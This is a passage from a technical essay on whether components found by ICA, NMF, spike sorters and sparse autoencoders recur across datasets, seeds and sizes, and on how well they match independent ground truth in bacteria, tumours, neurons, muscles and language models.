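Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, compared methods by how often their components recur across datasets. They decomposed 14 colorectal, 8 breast and 4 ovarian cancer datasets separately, then linked two components from different datasets if they were reciprocal best hits, meaning that each was the other's closest match by correlation. If component A correlates most strongly with B, but B correlates more strongly with a different component, A and B are not linked. Evolutionary biologists use the same rule to find corresponding genes in two species.

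The rule needs no threshold, but it also links components that have little in common. If two datasets have 100 components each and all 10,000 correlations between them are unrelated random numbers, each correlation has a 1 in 199 chance of being the largest in both its row and its column, so we would expect about 50 links by chance. Groups of links are better evidence, because if A is linked to B, and B to C in a third dataset, chance alone would link A to C only about once in 200 cases.

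Cantini and colleagues tested PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF, which forbids negative weights and activities) and three versions of ICA. The first, stabilised ICA, ran the algorithm many times, clustered the results and kept the cluster centres, ranked by stability. The second ran the algorithm only once. The third looked for activities independent across samples instead of weights independent across genes.

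In the colorectal data, 65 components from stabilised ICA (6.7 per cent) had no match in any other dataset, compared with 129 from NMF (about 13 per cent) and 173 from PCA (about 18 per cent). Stabilised ICA produced 2,900 links, roughly 1,000 more than the other two. A method that analyses all 14 datasets together and maximises the correlations between them produced 3,730.

The links formed many tight groups with stabilised ICA and with a single run of ICA, but far fewer when ICA made the activities independent. With PCA, only the first three components recurred consistently, which is partly to be expected because PCA cannot determine the axes when several directions have similar variance. However, NMF found as many groups as stabilised ICA in the colorectal data, and PCA found more in the ovarian data, although PCA's groups were smaller and two of them joined components from the same dataset.

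The four ovarian datasets contain the same 418 tumour samples, measured on three kinds of microarray and by RNA sequencing, so comparing them tests whether the instruments agree more than whether the components are reproducible. Although the samples were identical, the 390 pairs of components that stabilised ICA linked had an average correlation of only 0.396, so a typical pair shared about 16 per cent of its variance. Many individual links are therefore weak evidence that two components describe the same thing.

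### Sex, cell types and laboratory chemistry

Cantini and colleagues also checked the components against patients' sex, the tumours' rate of cell division and the amount of supporting tissue. Sex is the best check because it comes from clinical records, while the other two were averages of the expression of known genes and so came from the same measurements as the components. In one large colorectal dataset, stabilised ICA returned exactly one component strongly associated with each property. No NMF component predicted sex, and the first principal component combined cell division with supporting tissue.

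Some of the groups that recurred across colorectal datasets do not describe tumour cells or the gene programmes inside them. One followed GC content, the share of a gene's DNA made up of the bases G and C, which affects how efficiently laboratory chemistry copies and detects the gene's RNA. If the chemistry works slightly better in some samples than in others, thousands of measurements shift together. Because a gene's GC content is the same in every patient and laboratories use similar chemistry, the same component can appear in many datasets.

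Other groups of genes varied with the mixture of cells in the sample. A piece of tumour also contains immune cells, muscle and connective tissue. If one sample contains twice as many B cells as another, every gene that is active mainly in B cells appears twice as active, even if no cell has changed its behaviour. ICA can return this pattern as a component. That component reflects the composition of the tissue, so a biologist who looked for a regulator that switches on all these genes inside tumour cells would not find one.

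Cantini and colleagues used further data to tell these cases apart. Single-cell measurements confirmed that one group belonged to B cells and another to fibroblasts, which build connective tissue. They also added data from human tumours grown in mice. The tissue around these tumours comes from the mouse, which helps separate its signals from those of the tumour cells.

### Bacteria with known regulators

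A laboratory culture of bacteria contains one kind of cell, so tissue composition is not a problem. Bacteria also have simpler gene regulation. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA near certain genes and raises or lowers their expression, and the genes it controls are its regulon. In *Escherichia coli*, more than 75 per cent of genes are known targets of at most two transcription factors. Regulons are often small and overlap little, so if each component matched one regulon, its weights would be heavy-tailed and nearly independent of the other components' weights, which suits ICA.

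Sastry, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*, analysed 278 RNA-sequencing profiles that one laboratory produced under 154 conditions. They ran ICA 256 times from different random starts, clustered the results, and repeated this procedure 100 times. The 92 components that appeared in every repetition explained 68 per cent of the variation in expression. For each component, they kept only the genes with unusually large weights and compared these with a database of more than 7,000 regulatory interactions established by earlier experiments.

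Of the 92 components, 61 overlapped significantly with the regulon of a known regulator or a combination of regulators. Another 15 corresponded to genetic changes, such as a 39-gene deletion in one strain. These matches are clear because biologists had altered the genes or could read the change in the DNA. Ten contained genes with a common function but no known common regulator, and the remaining six had no explanation.

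The 61 matches vary in quality. On average, 78 per cent of the genes in a matched component were known targets of its regulator. The component for GlpR, which controls the use of glycerol, contained all nine of GlpR's known targets and no other genes. The component for Nac, which regulates the response to nitrogen starvation, consisted mostly of known targets but included only 6 per cent of Nac's known targets. For RpoS, which controls the general response to stress, only 37 per cent of the 107 genes in the component were known targets.

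That average somewhat overstates the agreement. Sastry and colleagues counted a gene as part of a component if its weight was large enough, and they chose the cut-off that gave the best agreement with known regulons. They also allowed combinations of up to three regulators and decided the final matches by hand. But a single cut-off applied to all the components cannot create 61 strong overlaps, so this tuning affects the percentage more than the main result.

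### Binding experiments and knock-outs

If a component matches a regulator, any genes in it that are not known targets of that regulator may be undiscovered ones. Sastry and colleagues tested this for MetJ, which controls production of the amino acid methionine, by mapping where the protein binds to DNA. Its component had 17 genes, of which 11 were known targets, and they found MetJ binding sites upstream of all 17. For CysB, which controls sulphur uptake, they found sites upstream of all but one of the genes in two related components. However, they detected no binding near 9 of the 11 genes that the database assigned to these regulators but ICA had left out.

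These results are strong evidence that the two regulators are sources of the components, because the binding measurements don't depend on expression data. The evidence is slightly weaker than it would be if every gene counted separately. Bacteria often copy neighbouring genes into RNA together from one binding site, so the 17 genes provide fewer than 17 separate confirmations. The group also tested only two of the 61 matches this way.

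Knocking out (disabling) a gene can show whether two components should be separate. Two components overlapped with the set of genes regulated by the protein PurR, which represses genes for making the building blocks of DNA and RNA. One contained mainly genes for making purines, and the other mainly genes for making pyrimidines. Disabling PurR raised the activity of the purine component and left that of the pyrimidine component unchanged, so ICA had correctly split a group of genes that the database listed as one.

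ICA also merged regulators that biologists know to be separate. Sastry and colleagues designed ten new experiments to activate 20 regulators, and 15 responded as predicted. Seven of the experiments activated two regulators at once, and in two of those seven, ICA returned one component for the pair.

### ICA against other ways of grouping genes

Sastry and colleagues also ran sparse PCA, which looks for high-variance components with few non-zero weights, and its components overlapped significantly less with known regulons. They conclude that independence matters more than sparsity. The comparison can't fully establish this, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

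A separate group in Ghent made a broader comparison. In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018) tested 42 methods for finding groups of related genes on nine datasets from *E. coli*, yeast, humans and simulations. They scored each method by how well its groups agreed with known regulatory networks, relative to randomly shuffled versions of those networks. They chose each method's settings on one dataset and tested them on another, so that methods would not benefit from settings tuned to one dataset. Variants of ICA scored best overall, ahead of conventional clustering, which groups genes by how similar their expression is across all samples.

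However, Saelens and colleagues also found that ICA lost accuracy faster than other methods as the number of samples fell, and that clustering did better on small datasets. On human data, no method scored better than chance under the original scoring system. They attribute this to false entries in the human reference network and used a more lenient score instead. The benchmark therefore provides much less evidence about tumours than about bacteria.

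### The same regulators in other datasets

Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, tested whether components recur across datasets as well as whether they match known regulators. They decomposed five *E. coli* datasets separately, two from RNA sequencing and three from microarrays. They matched components from different datasets if each was the other's best hit and their correlation was at least 0.3. Of the 336 components, 151 had a match in another dataset, and 110 of those corresponded to a known regulator. Only one component that followed a genetic change had a match, which is expected because different studies alter different genes. Three of the five datasets came from the same research group, so the comparison is only partly independent.

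More than half of the components had no match, but many of these may still be real. ICA can find a regulator only if its activity varies, and each dataset covered different growth conditions. Small datasets also gave components that mixed the genes of different regulators. A component for CysB appeared in all five datasets, but in the smallest, with 56 samples, it also included genes controlled by several other regulators. A weighted sum of ten components from the largest dataset reproduced about half of the variation in this mixed component. Reciprocal best hits match components only one to one, so they miss this kind of relationship.

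One component appeared in four of the datasets but matched no regulon in the databases. Its recurrence made it worth explaining, so Sastry and colleagues compared its 54 genes with a published list of 428 genes that the bacterium turns down when a small molecule, ppGpp, binds to the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The list included 48 of the 54, compared with about six expected by chance, so this binding is a likely source of the component.

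### Results up to 2026

The San Diego laboratory that produced the two earlier *E. coli* studies repeated the analysis with 584 profiles, leaving out all mutant strains, in *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* (Bajpe, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expression profiles | 278 | 584 |
| Components | 92 | 115 |
| Match a known regulator or combination | 61 | 77 |
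| Follow a genetic change | 15 | None (no mutants) |
| Common function, no known regulator | 10 | 6 |
| Driven by a single gene | Not listed separately | 23 |
| Unexplained | 6 | 9 |

The share that matches known regulators is almost the same, at about two-thirds. Doubling the data did not remove the unexplained components. Bajpe and colleagues think the 23 single-gene components probably reflect noise. Kairov and colleagues took a more favourable view of similar components in tumours. About half of the 115 components had a match in an earlier collection of 1,035 profiles, but the two collections share 150 samples, so this is not a fully independent test of reproducibility.

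*A systems-level atlas of carbon-response transcriptional states in Escherichia coli* (2026) covers bacteria grown on 43 carbon sources, such as sugars. Of its 137 components, 31 contained an unusually large share of genes for using carbon, and 25 of those changed their activity with the carbon source. The experimenters chose the carbon source, so these changes link the components to a known cause. Of the atlas's 881 profiles, 535 come from the earlier collection.

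*The iModulon framework* (Kim, Catoiu and colleagues, 2026), a review partly by the San Diego laboratory, describes a database of 71 decompositions from 53 species. Thirteen groups of genes recur across distantly related bacteria. This recurrence is harder to attribute to one laboratory's habits than a match between two *E. coli* datasets is, although the same software produced all the components. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated runs may not remove every artifact, and they consider a wide range of growth conditions the best protection. Biologists know few regulons in many of these species, so they cannot yet repeat the comparison with known regulons that made the *E. coli* results convincing.

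## Spike sorting: components checked against independently recorded cells

Biologists could check the *E. coli* components against lists of known regulators, but those lists don't record how active each regulator was in each sample. Neuroscientists sometimes have a separate record of a nerve cell's activity, from a second electrode in or beside the cell that registers every time it fires. They can then check a component against that record spike by spike.

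Nerve cells signal with spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from many nearby cells, and spike sorting means working out which cell fired each one. Modern probes make this easier by recording each spike at several electrodes. The widely used Neuropixels probe, a thin needle, records from 384 electrodes about 20 micrometres apart, roughly 30,000 times a second. A spike fades over tens of micrometres, so each cell produces a characteristic pattern on a few neighbouring electrodes. Neuroscientists call this pattern the cell's template.

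*Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that most spike-sorting programs, called sorters, share. A sorter finds peaks in the voltage, groups those with similar shapes, and averages each group to estimate a template. It then searches the recording again for every occurrence of each template and produces a list of units, each with its firing times. A unit is a component, and the cell it is supposed to represent is the source. A sorter may merge the spikes of two cells into one unit or split one cell's spikes between two units.

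### Template matching as sparse coding

The final step, template matching, treats the recording as a sum of templates placed at different times:

x(t) = b₁T₁(t − t₁) + b₂T₂(t − t₂) + … + noise

Here Tₖ is the template of the cell that fired spike k, tₖ is the time of the spike and bₖ is its strength. This is a mixture of filtered sources, like voices in an echoing room, except that each source is silent most of the time.

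It is also a form of sparse coding in which the dictionary contains a copy of every template at every possible time. With 500 cells, one second of recording has 15 million atoms but only 11.5 million measurements, so the dictionary is overcomplete. If the cells fire five times a second on average, only about 2,500 of those atoms are active. Unlike Olshausen and Field's algorithm, most sorters learn the atoms by clustering and then keep them fixed while finding the active ones.

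Kilosort, the most widely used family of sorters, looks for them with a method called matching pursuit. It finds the template and time that best match the recording, subtracts that template at the best-fitting strength, and repeats the search on what is left. This can go wrong when two cells with similar templates fire together. Suppose the templates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and both cells fire at a strength of 1. Either template then matches the sum with a strength of 1.8. After the algorithm subtracts the first, the second matches the remainder with a strength of only 0.36, and the algorithm may discard it as noise. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the strengths whenever it adds a template, so it would correct both to 1, but only if it accepted the second template.

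Garcia and colleagues compared four such methods on simulated recordings, giving each the true templates. The best method at recovering overlapping spikes also used copies of the templates shifted by less than one sample. All four became much more accurate as the spikes grew stronger relative to the noise.

### Counting matched, missed and false spikes

To score a unit, the analyst compares its firing times with those of the true cell. A true positive is a spike that appears in both lists within a small tolerance, usually between 0.2 and 1 millisecond. A miss appears only in the true list, and a false positive appears only in the unit's list. Three scores follow from these counts:

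precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

accuracy = true positives / (true positives + false positives + misses)

Suppose a cell fires 1,000 spikes, and the sorter assigns 900 spikes to the matching unit, 850 of them correctly. The sorter then has 50 false positives and 150 misses. Precision is 0.94, recall is 0.85, and accuracy is 850/1,050, or 0.81.

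Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) explain in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* that false positives can make two cells appear to interact when they do not. Missed spikes make a cell seem less active than it is and can also produce false correlations.

The analyst must also decide which unit to compare with which cell. Some benchmarks compare each cell with its best-matching unit. Others, including *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, pair units and cells one to one, so that one unit cannot count as a success for two cells.

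### What each kind of ground truth leaves out

The most direct ground truth comes from a paired recording, in which one electrode touches or enters a cell while a probe records nearby. *Benchmarking spike source localization algorithms in high density probes* (2025) uses recordings of the same neurons from a Neuropixels probe and a patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed to the cell. The noise and the spikes are real, and the firing times do not depend on any sorter. But paired recordings are difficult to make and usually identify only one cell. If a sorter returns 300 units, the experimenter can score the one that matches this cell but cannot tell whether the other 299 are cells or artifacts.

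Hybrid recordings provide more known cells. The experimenter adds templates from other recordings to a real recording at chosen times, which preserves the real background activity. The added spikes may still be unrealistic. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, acknowledge that their added cells fired at random, independently of neighbouring cells, and that they did not choose templates from the same brain region. An unmatched unit is also ambiguous, because it may be a real cell from the original recording.

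Probes drift through the tissue during a recording, so the added spikes have to move in the same way as the real ones. The experimenter estimates this movement with an algorithm. Garcia and colleagues point out that a sorter that uses the same algorithm to correct for drift has an unfair advantage, because it undoes exactly the movement the experimenter added.

In a full simulation, every spike is known, so the analyst can identify false units as well as missed cells. *MEArec* describes one widely used simulator. However, simulations are not fully realistic. Garcia and colleagues note that nearly all detailed cell models come from tissue outside the body, where spikes have different shapes. Their own simulator uses simple formulas for the spikes and simpler noise than real recordings contain.

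### SpikeForest

Developers of a new sorter usually publish a comparison with older ones, and may unintentionally choose simulations that favor their own method. Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest to make the comparison independent of any one developer. It automatically runs ten sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known units. Nearly all of these units come from simulations, but the collection also includes 174 original paired recordings, each with one known cell.

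No sorter was the most accurate for every group of recordings, but IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the best in at least six groups. MountainSort4 did particularly well with one to four electrodes, and IronClust did well on simulations and on recordings with drift.

Accuracy depended heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the peak of a cell's average spike divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The main published comparison averages accuracy only over cells with a ratio above 8, so its averages describe the easier cells. With typical noise of 10 microvolts, these are cells with spikes larger than 80 microvolts. KiloSort2 remained accurate for some, but not all, of the weaker cells that other sorters lost. In one set of 15 paired recordings, only 11 cells had a signal strong enough for any sorter to find. With so few cells, a single mistaken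 split or merger can shift a sorter's average by 0.05 and change which sorter ranks first.

On paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, while on simulations the reverse was often true. Magland and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulations did not reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real tissue. This matters because most of the known cells come from simulations.

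A sorter could also return hundreds of false units without lowering its SpikeForest scores, because they are based only on the best match for each known cell. The original KiloSort was especially likely to do so because the user set the number of units in advance, much as an ICA user sets the model order.

One group of recordings had no ground truth, only units that people had sorted by hand. In these recordings, Klusta, an older sorter substantially less accurate than the others on most of the data, found the most units with an accuracy above 0.8. The sorters therefore ranked differently when compared with human judgment than when compared with known cells.

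### Benchmarks up to 2026

Later benchmarks use more realistic data and newer sorters. In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (2024), Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues built simulations from electrical fields they had measured at closely spaced points in real experiments. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues tested Kilosort4 on hybrid data. They made five copies of each of 96 Neuropixels recordings and added ten known cells to every copy, for a total of 4,800 added cells.

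Kilosort4 matched 3,652 of these cells (76 per cent), while the earlier Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63 per cent). The difference was greatest for weak signals. A match required an accuracy of only 0.2, which two lists of 1,000 spikes reach if they share 333. Among cells that both sorters found, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of the true spikes but also included slightly more false ones.

Garcia and colleagues used simulations of 500 cells to find out which step causes the errors. Even when they gave several clustering algorithms the exact time of every spike, the best algorithm recovered only 420 cells well. Most of the failures were cells with weak signals, and firing rate mattered less.

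Drift caused much larger losses. When the probe moves, a cell's template changes, which violates the assumption of a fixed mixing matrix. Sorters correct for this by estimating the movement and calculating what the electrodes would have recorded if they had stayed still. Garcia and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate but the calculation blurred the signals. They recommend skipping the correction if the estimated movement is less than 10 micrometres.

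They then assembled a new sorter, Lupin, from the best-performing method for each step. On the simulations, Lupin was more accurate than Kilosort4 and returned fewer false units. They call this somewhat expected, because they had chosen its parts using the same kind of simulated data. On three real recordings, Lupin and Kilosort4 found similar numbers of good units. These units were rated by automatic programs rather than checked against known cells, and two of those programs had been tuned on recordings sorted with Kilosort4.

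### When several sorters find the same unit

Most laboratories have no ground truth for their own recordings, but they can run several sorters and see which units recur. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, tested how reliable this agreement is. They ran six sorters with default settings on 15 minutes of Neuropixels data from a mouse. To compare two units, they used the accuracy formula with one sorter's spike list in place of the true one, and counted a match if the score was at least 0.5. Two units with 1,000 spikes each reach that score if they share at least 667.

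The six sorters each returned between 187 and 628 units, for a total of 2,031. All six agreed on only 33 units, and two or more agreed on 263. Recordings from another laboratory and from a retina gave similar results.

They then simulated ten minutes of activity from 250 cells. The sorters returned 1,921 units in total, and all six agreed on 139. Buccino and colleagues report this as 7 per cent agreement, which is misleadingly low because a cell found by all six sorters appears six times in the total but only once in the 139. Those 139 matches account for 834 of the 1,921 units, or 43 per cent. By the same calculation, the 33 matches in the mouse recording account for only about 10 per cent of the units, so agreement there was poor even by this measure.

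The simulation also showed which units were true. Kilosort2 returned 415 units:

| Kilosort2's units in the simulation | Number |
|---|---|
| Closely match a simulated cell | 245 |
| Match no cell (false units) | 147 |
| Repeat a cell that another unit matches better | 21 |
| Combine two or more cells | 2 |

Kilosort2 found nearly every cell, but more than a third of its units were false. Only 4 of the 147 false units matched a unit from any other sorter, and the other five sorters showed the same pattern. Most true units did have a match. Comparing Kilosort2 with IronClust alone correctly identified 96 per cent of the false units and 95 per cent of the true ones. Other small combinations of sorters were less reliable, because a cell that only one sorter had found looked like a false unit.

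This is strong evidence that disagreement between sorters can reveal artifacts of a particular algorithm, but weaker evidence that the units the sorters agree on are real in a living brain. The simulated cells fired independently and the added noise was Gaussian, so there were few disturbances that several sorters could mistake for the same cell. Most sorters also follow similar steps, so they may all merge two cells with almost identical templates into one unit.

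For the mouse recording, the researchers could compare the agreed units only with human judgment. Two experts inspected Kilosort2's output and decided which units to keep, merge or split. They agreed on 226 of 351 units. Of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter also found, 85 per cent matched the first expert's list and 90 per cent matched the second's. For units that only Kilosort2 found, the figures were 19 and 24 per cent.

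A sorter that does well in one simulation may do poorly in another. In *SimSort* (2025), Kilosort2 averaged only 0.51 accuracy on a different simulated dataset, compared with 0.84 for MountainSort4 and 0.85 for SimSort, the new sorter the paper introduces. Researchers now also build simulated benchmarks for sparse autoencoders.

### Spikes that come too close together

After a cell fires, it cannot fire again for a millisecond or more, an interval called the refractory period. If a unit contains two spikes closer together than that, at least one must be noise or come from another cell. Analysts can count these violations without ground truth.

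Suppose a sorter merges two cells that each fire five times a second, independently. In ten minutes the merged unit collects 6,000 spikes, and about 75 pairs of them will be closer together than a refractory period of 2.5 milliseconds allows. If all the spikes had come at random times, with no refractory period, there would have been about 150 such pairs. The ratio of the observed number of pairs to the number expected at random, here about a half, is a common measure of contamination.

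The test has little power when cells fire rarely. If each of the two cells fires once every five seconds, the expected number of violations in ten minutes is 0.12. About nine times out of ten, the merged unit will have none, although half its spikes come from the wrong cell. Two cells that take turns firing can also merge without causing violations. The test cannot detect missed spikes, so if a sorter splits one cell into two units, both will pass. A sorter that automatically discards any spike that follows too soon after another would pass whatever its units contained.

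Benchmarks confirm that the test misses many errors. When Buccino and colleagues removed Kilosort2 units with an estimated contamination above 20 per cent, 93 of the 147 false units remained and four good ones were lost. A high signal-to-noise ratio did not identify the true units either, because many false units had one too.

Magland and colleagues compared the violation ratio with true accuracy in one set of simulated recordings. A low ratio predicted high accuracy for IronClust but not for KiloSort or SpyKING CIRCUS. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the firing rate was a useful predictor. A quality threshold developed for one sorter therefore may not work for another.

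### Motor units in muscle

Muscle researchers face a similar problem and often solve it with blind source separation. A motor unit is one nerve cell in the spinal cord and all the muscle fibres it controls. Each time the nerve cell fires, its fibres produce an electrical pulse. Researchers usually record these pulses with a grid of dozens of electrodes on the skin, where the pulses of many units overlap. Separating the units reveals when individual nerve cells fired.

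Each motor unit reaches each electrode through a filter, since its pulse lasts for many samples. The algorithm adds delayed copies of every channel, which makes the filtered mixture approximately instantaneous, and then separates it much as ICA does. The sources suit this method very well because their excess kurtosis is high. A unit that fires ten times a second, recorded at 2,000 samples a second, is a signal that is 1 in one sample out of 200 and 0 in the rest. Its excess kurtosis is about 195, far higher than a Laplacian source's. Because of the delayed copies, the algorithm can return the same unit several times with different delays, and the analyst has to remove the duplicates.

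To check the result, researchers insert a needle or fine wires into the muscle and record from the skin and the muscle at once. The inserted electrodes pick up fewer fibres, whose signals are easier to tell apart. They decompose the two recordings separately and look for units with the same firing times, allowing for a fixed delay. They measure agreement with the same formula as accuracy. If the skin recording gives 600 firings and the inserted electrodes give 580, with 560 in common, the agreement is 560/620, or 90 per cent.

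Such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance. If an unrelated unit fires ten times a second and the tolerance is half a millisecond either way, only about 1 per cent of firings will coincide. The check is also stronger than agreement between two sorters on one recording, because noise at a skin electrode is unlikely to resemble the signal from a wire inside the muscle.

This check is weaker than a patch clamp because an algorithm or an expert also had to sort the spikes from the inserted electrodes. When the two lists disagree, either could be wrong. The check also covers only units that both sets of electrodes detect. Skin electrodes mainly detect large units near the surface, while a needle samples the fibres around its tip, so most units in the skin recording usually have no counterpart in the needle recording. Researchers generally make these comparisons during steady contractions,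 and the results may not carry over to movement, when the muscle shifts under the skin and changes the shape of the pulses.

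## Dictionaries learned from language models: what repeats across seeds and sizes

Researchers can record all of a language model's activations, but nobody has an independent list of its features, the meaningful properties of the input that the network computes. Such a list would be the equivalent of the second electrode that registers each time a nerve cell fires. If an SAE works as hoped, each latent matches one feature, much as each ICA component should match one source.

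This section examines the claim that an SAE finds the features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that many researchers hope to use SAEs to list every feature of a model, which might let them check that it will never lie. This hope depends on there being a single correct list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would serve as well), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers can test whether an SAE's latents are unique by retraining it with a different seed, and whether they are complete and atomic by changing the number of latents.

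### Matching latents from two runs

An SAE's latents come in arbitrary order, so researchers have to match latents between runs. They usually compare the cosine of the angle between their atoms, and often count two latents as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match. In 768 dimensions, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given atom. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "matching" atoms can still differ considerably.

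The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest counterpart, but several latents may then share one partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Take these invented cosines:

| | Run 2, latent A | Run 2, latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Run 1, latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Under the nearest-counterpart rule, latents 1 and 2 both match A. The one-to-one rule pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, because 0.65 + 0.85 is more than 0.95 + 0.30. Latent 1 then falls below the threshold, even though it has a near-copy in the other run. Such cases are rare in practice. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches with either rule, and so did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

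The threshold for counting a latent as stable matters more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it reduced the share of stable latents in every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stayed the same. Other researchers avoid a threshold by reporting the average cosine, but different situations can produce the same average. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average of about 0.5 for SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model. Half the atoms could have returned exactly while the other half had no counterpart, or every atom could have turned by 60 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest the former as a first approximation. This is plausible because Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines for a language model fell into two groups, one high and one low.

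### How many latents return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by comparing atoms and once by comparing encoder weights, which compute a latent's activity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30 per cent were shared.

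Adding more runs produced matches for some of the remaining latents. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share was falling more slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so pooling a few more runs would probably not yield a complete list.

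Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict fairly accurately where the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. If the citation latent matches a feature of the model, the second SAE missed that feature. The low overlap is therefore clearer evidence that each dictionary is incomplete than that the unmatched latents are false. But on average, latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

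Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. They also warn that a shared seed can create agreement. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, so an earlier success in matching its latents across layers probably depended on that choice.

### ReLU and TopK autoencoders

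The type of SAE also affects stability. The basic type, the ReLU SAE, uses the absolute-value penalty of classical sparse coding. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2, another small language model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of those runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The table compares these TopK SAEs with three other types of SAE of the same size. JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several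 values of k.

| Type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more stable the SAE, the less accurately it reconstructs the activations. Longer training made the TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8 per cent of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

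### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested which latents matter by switching off randomly chosen groups of stable or unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the team switched off four times as many. Switching off the unstable latents still hardly changed reconstruction accuracy, whereas switching off the smaller group of stable latents reduced it much more. The team found the same pattern when they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Stable latents therefore account for most of what the SAE captures. These results are averages over groups, so a few individual unstable latents could still be important.

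Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of automatic explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. A typical explanation for an unstable latent was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a typical one for a stable latent was phrases that express purpose, such as "so as to".

An unstable latent may be one of many possible descriptions of something that does repeat across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the subspace spanned by one run's unstable atoms also described the unstable atoms of other runs well. The individual atoms changed while the subspace stayed much the same, just as repeated ICA runs can find the same plane but choose different axes within it. Data with a planted plane of features produced the same pattern.

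The unstable atoms' subspace is low-dimensional only compared with that of the stable atoms. The unstable atoms effectively filled about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so overlap alone would be weak evidence that different runs share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier on one run to recognise unstable atoms by their direction, and it worked about as well on another run. They do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

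### Stable functions with unstable atoms

SAEs trained on scientific neural networks show a similar contrast. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs with different seeds on each of its networks for solving physical equations, and found that the atoms were not stable across seeds. But causal localisation, a measure of how concentrated the latents' effects are, was stable when the physics network itself was retrained with a new seed. The paper concludes that localisation is a property of the network, not of a particular SAE's decomposition.

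This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the comparison, because the atoms varied when the SAE's seed changed, while localisation stayed stable when the physics network's seed changed. Measuring localisation with several SAEs trained on the same network would test it directly. A summary measure like localisation can also stay stable when the latents change, because many different sets of latents can have equally concentrated effects.

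*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows particular latents across four seeds. A latent that was more active for cleaner detector events had a counterpart in every run, and in three of the four it met the criteria set for the original. A second latent met them only in the original run, although similar latents appeared in the others. In one run, two latents shared a role related to event brightness that a single latent had played elsewhere. One-to-one matching would count at most one of them as a match, even if together they did the same job.

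### What larger dictionaries add

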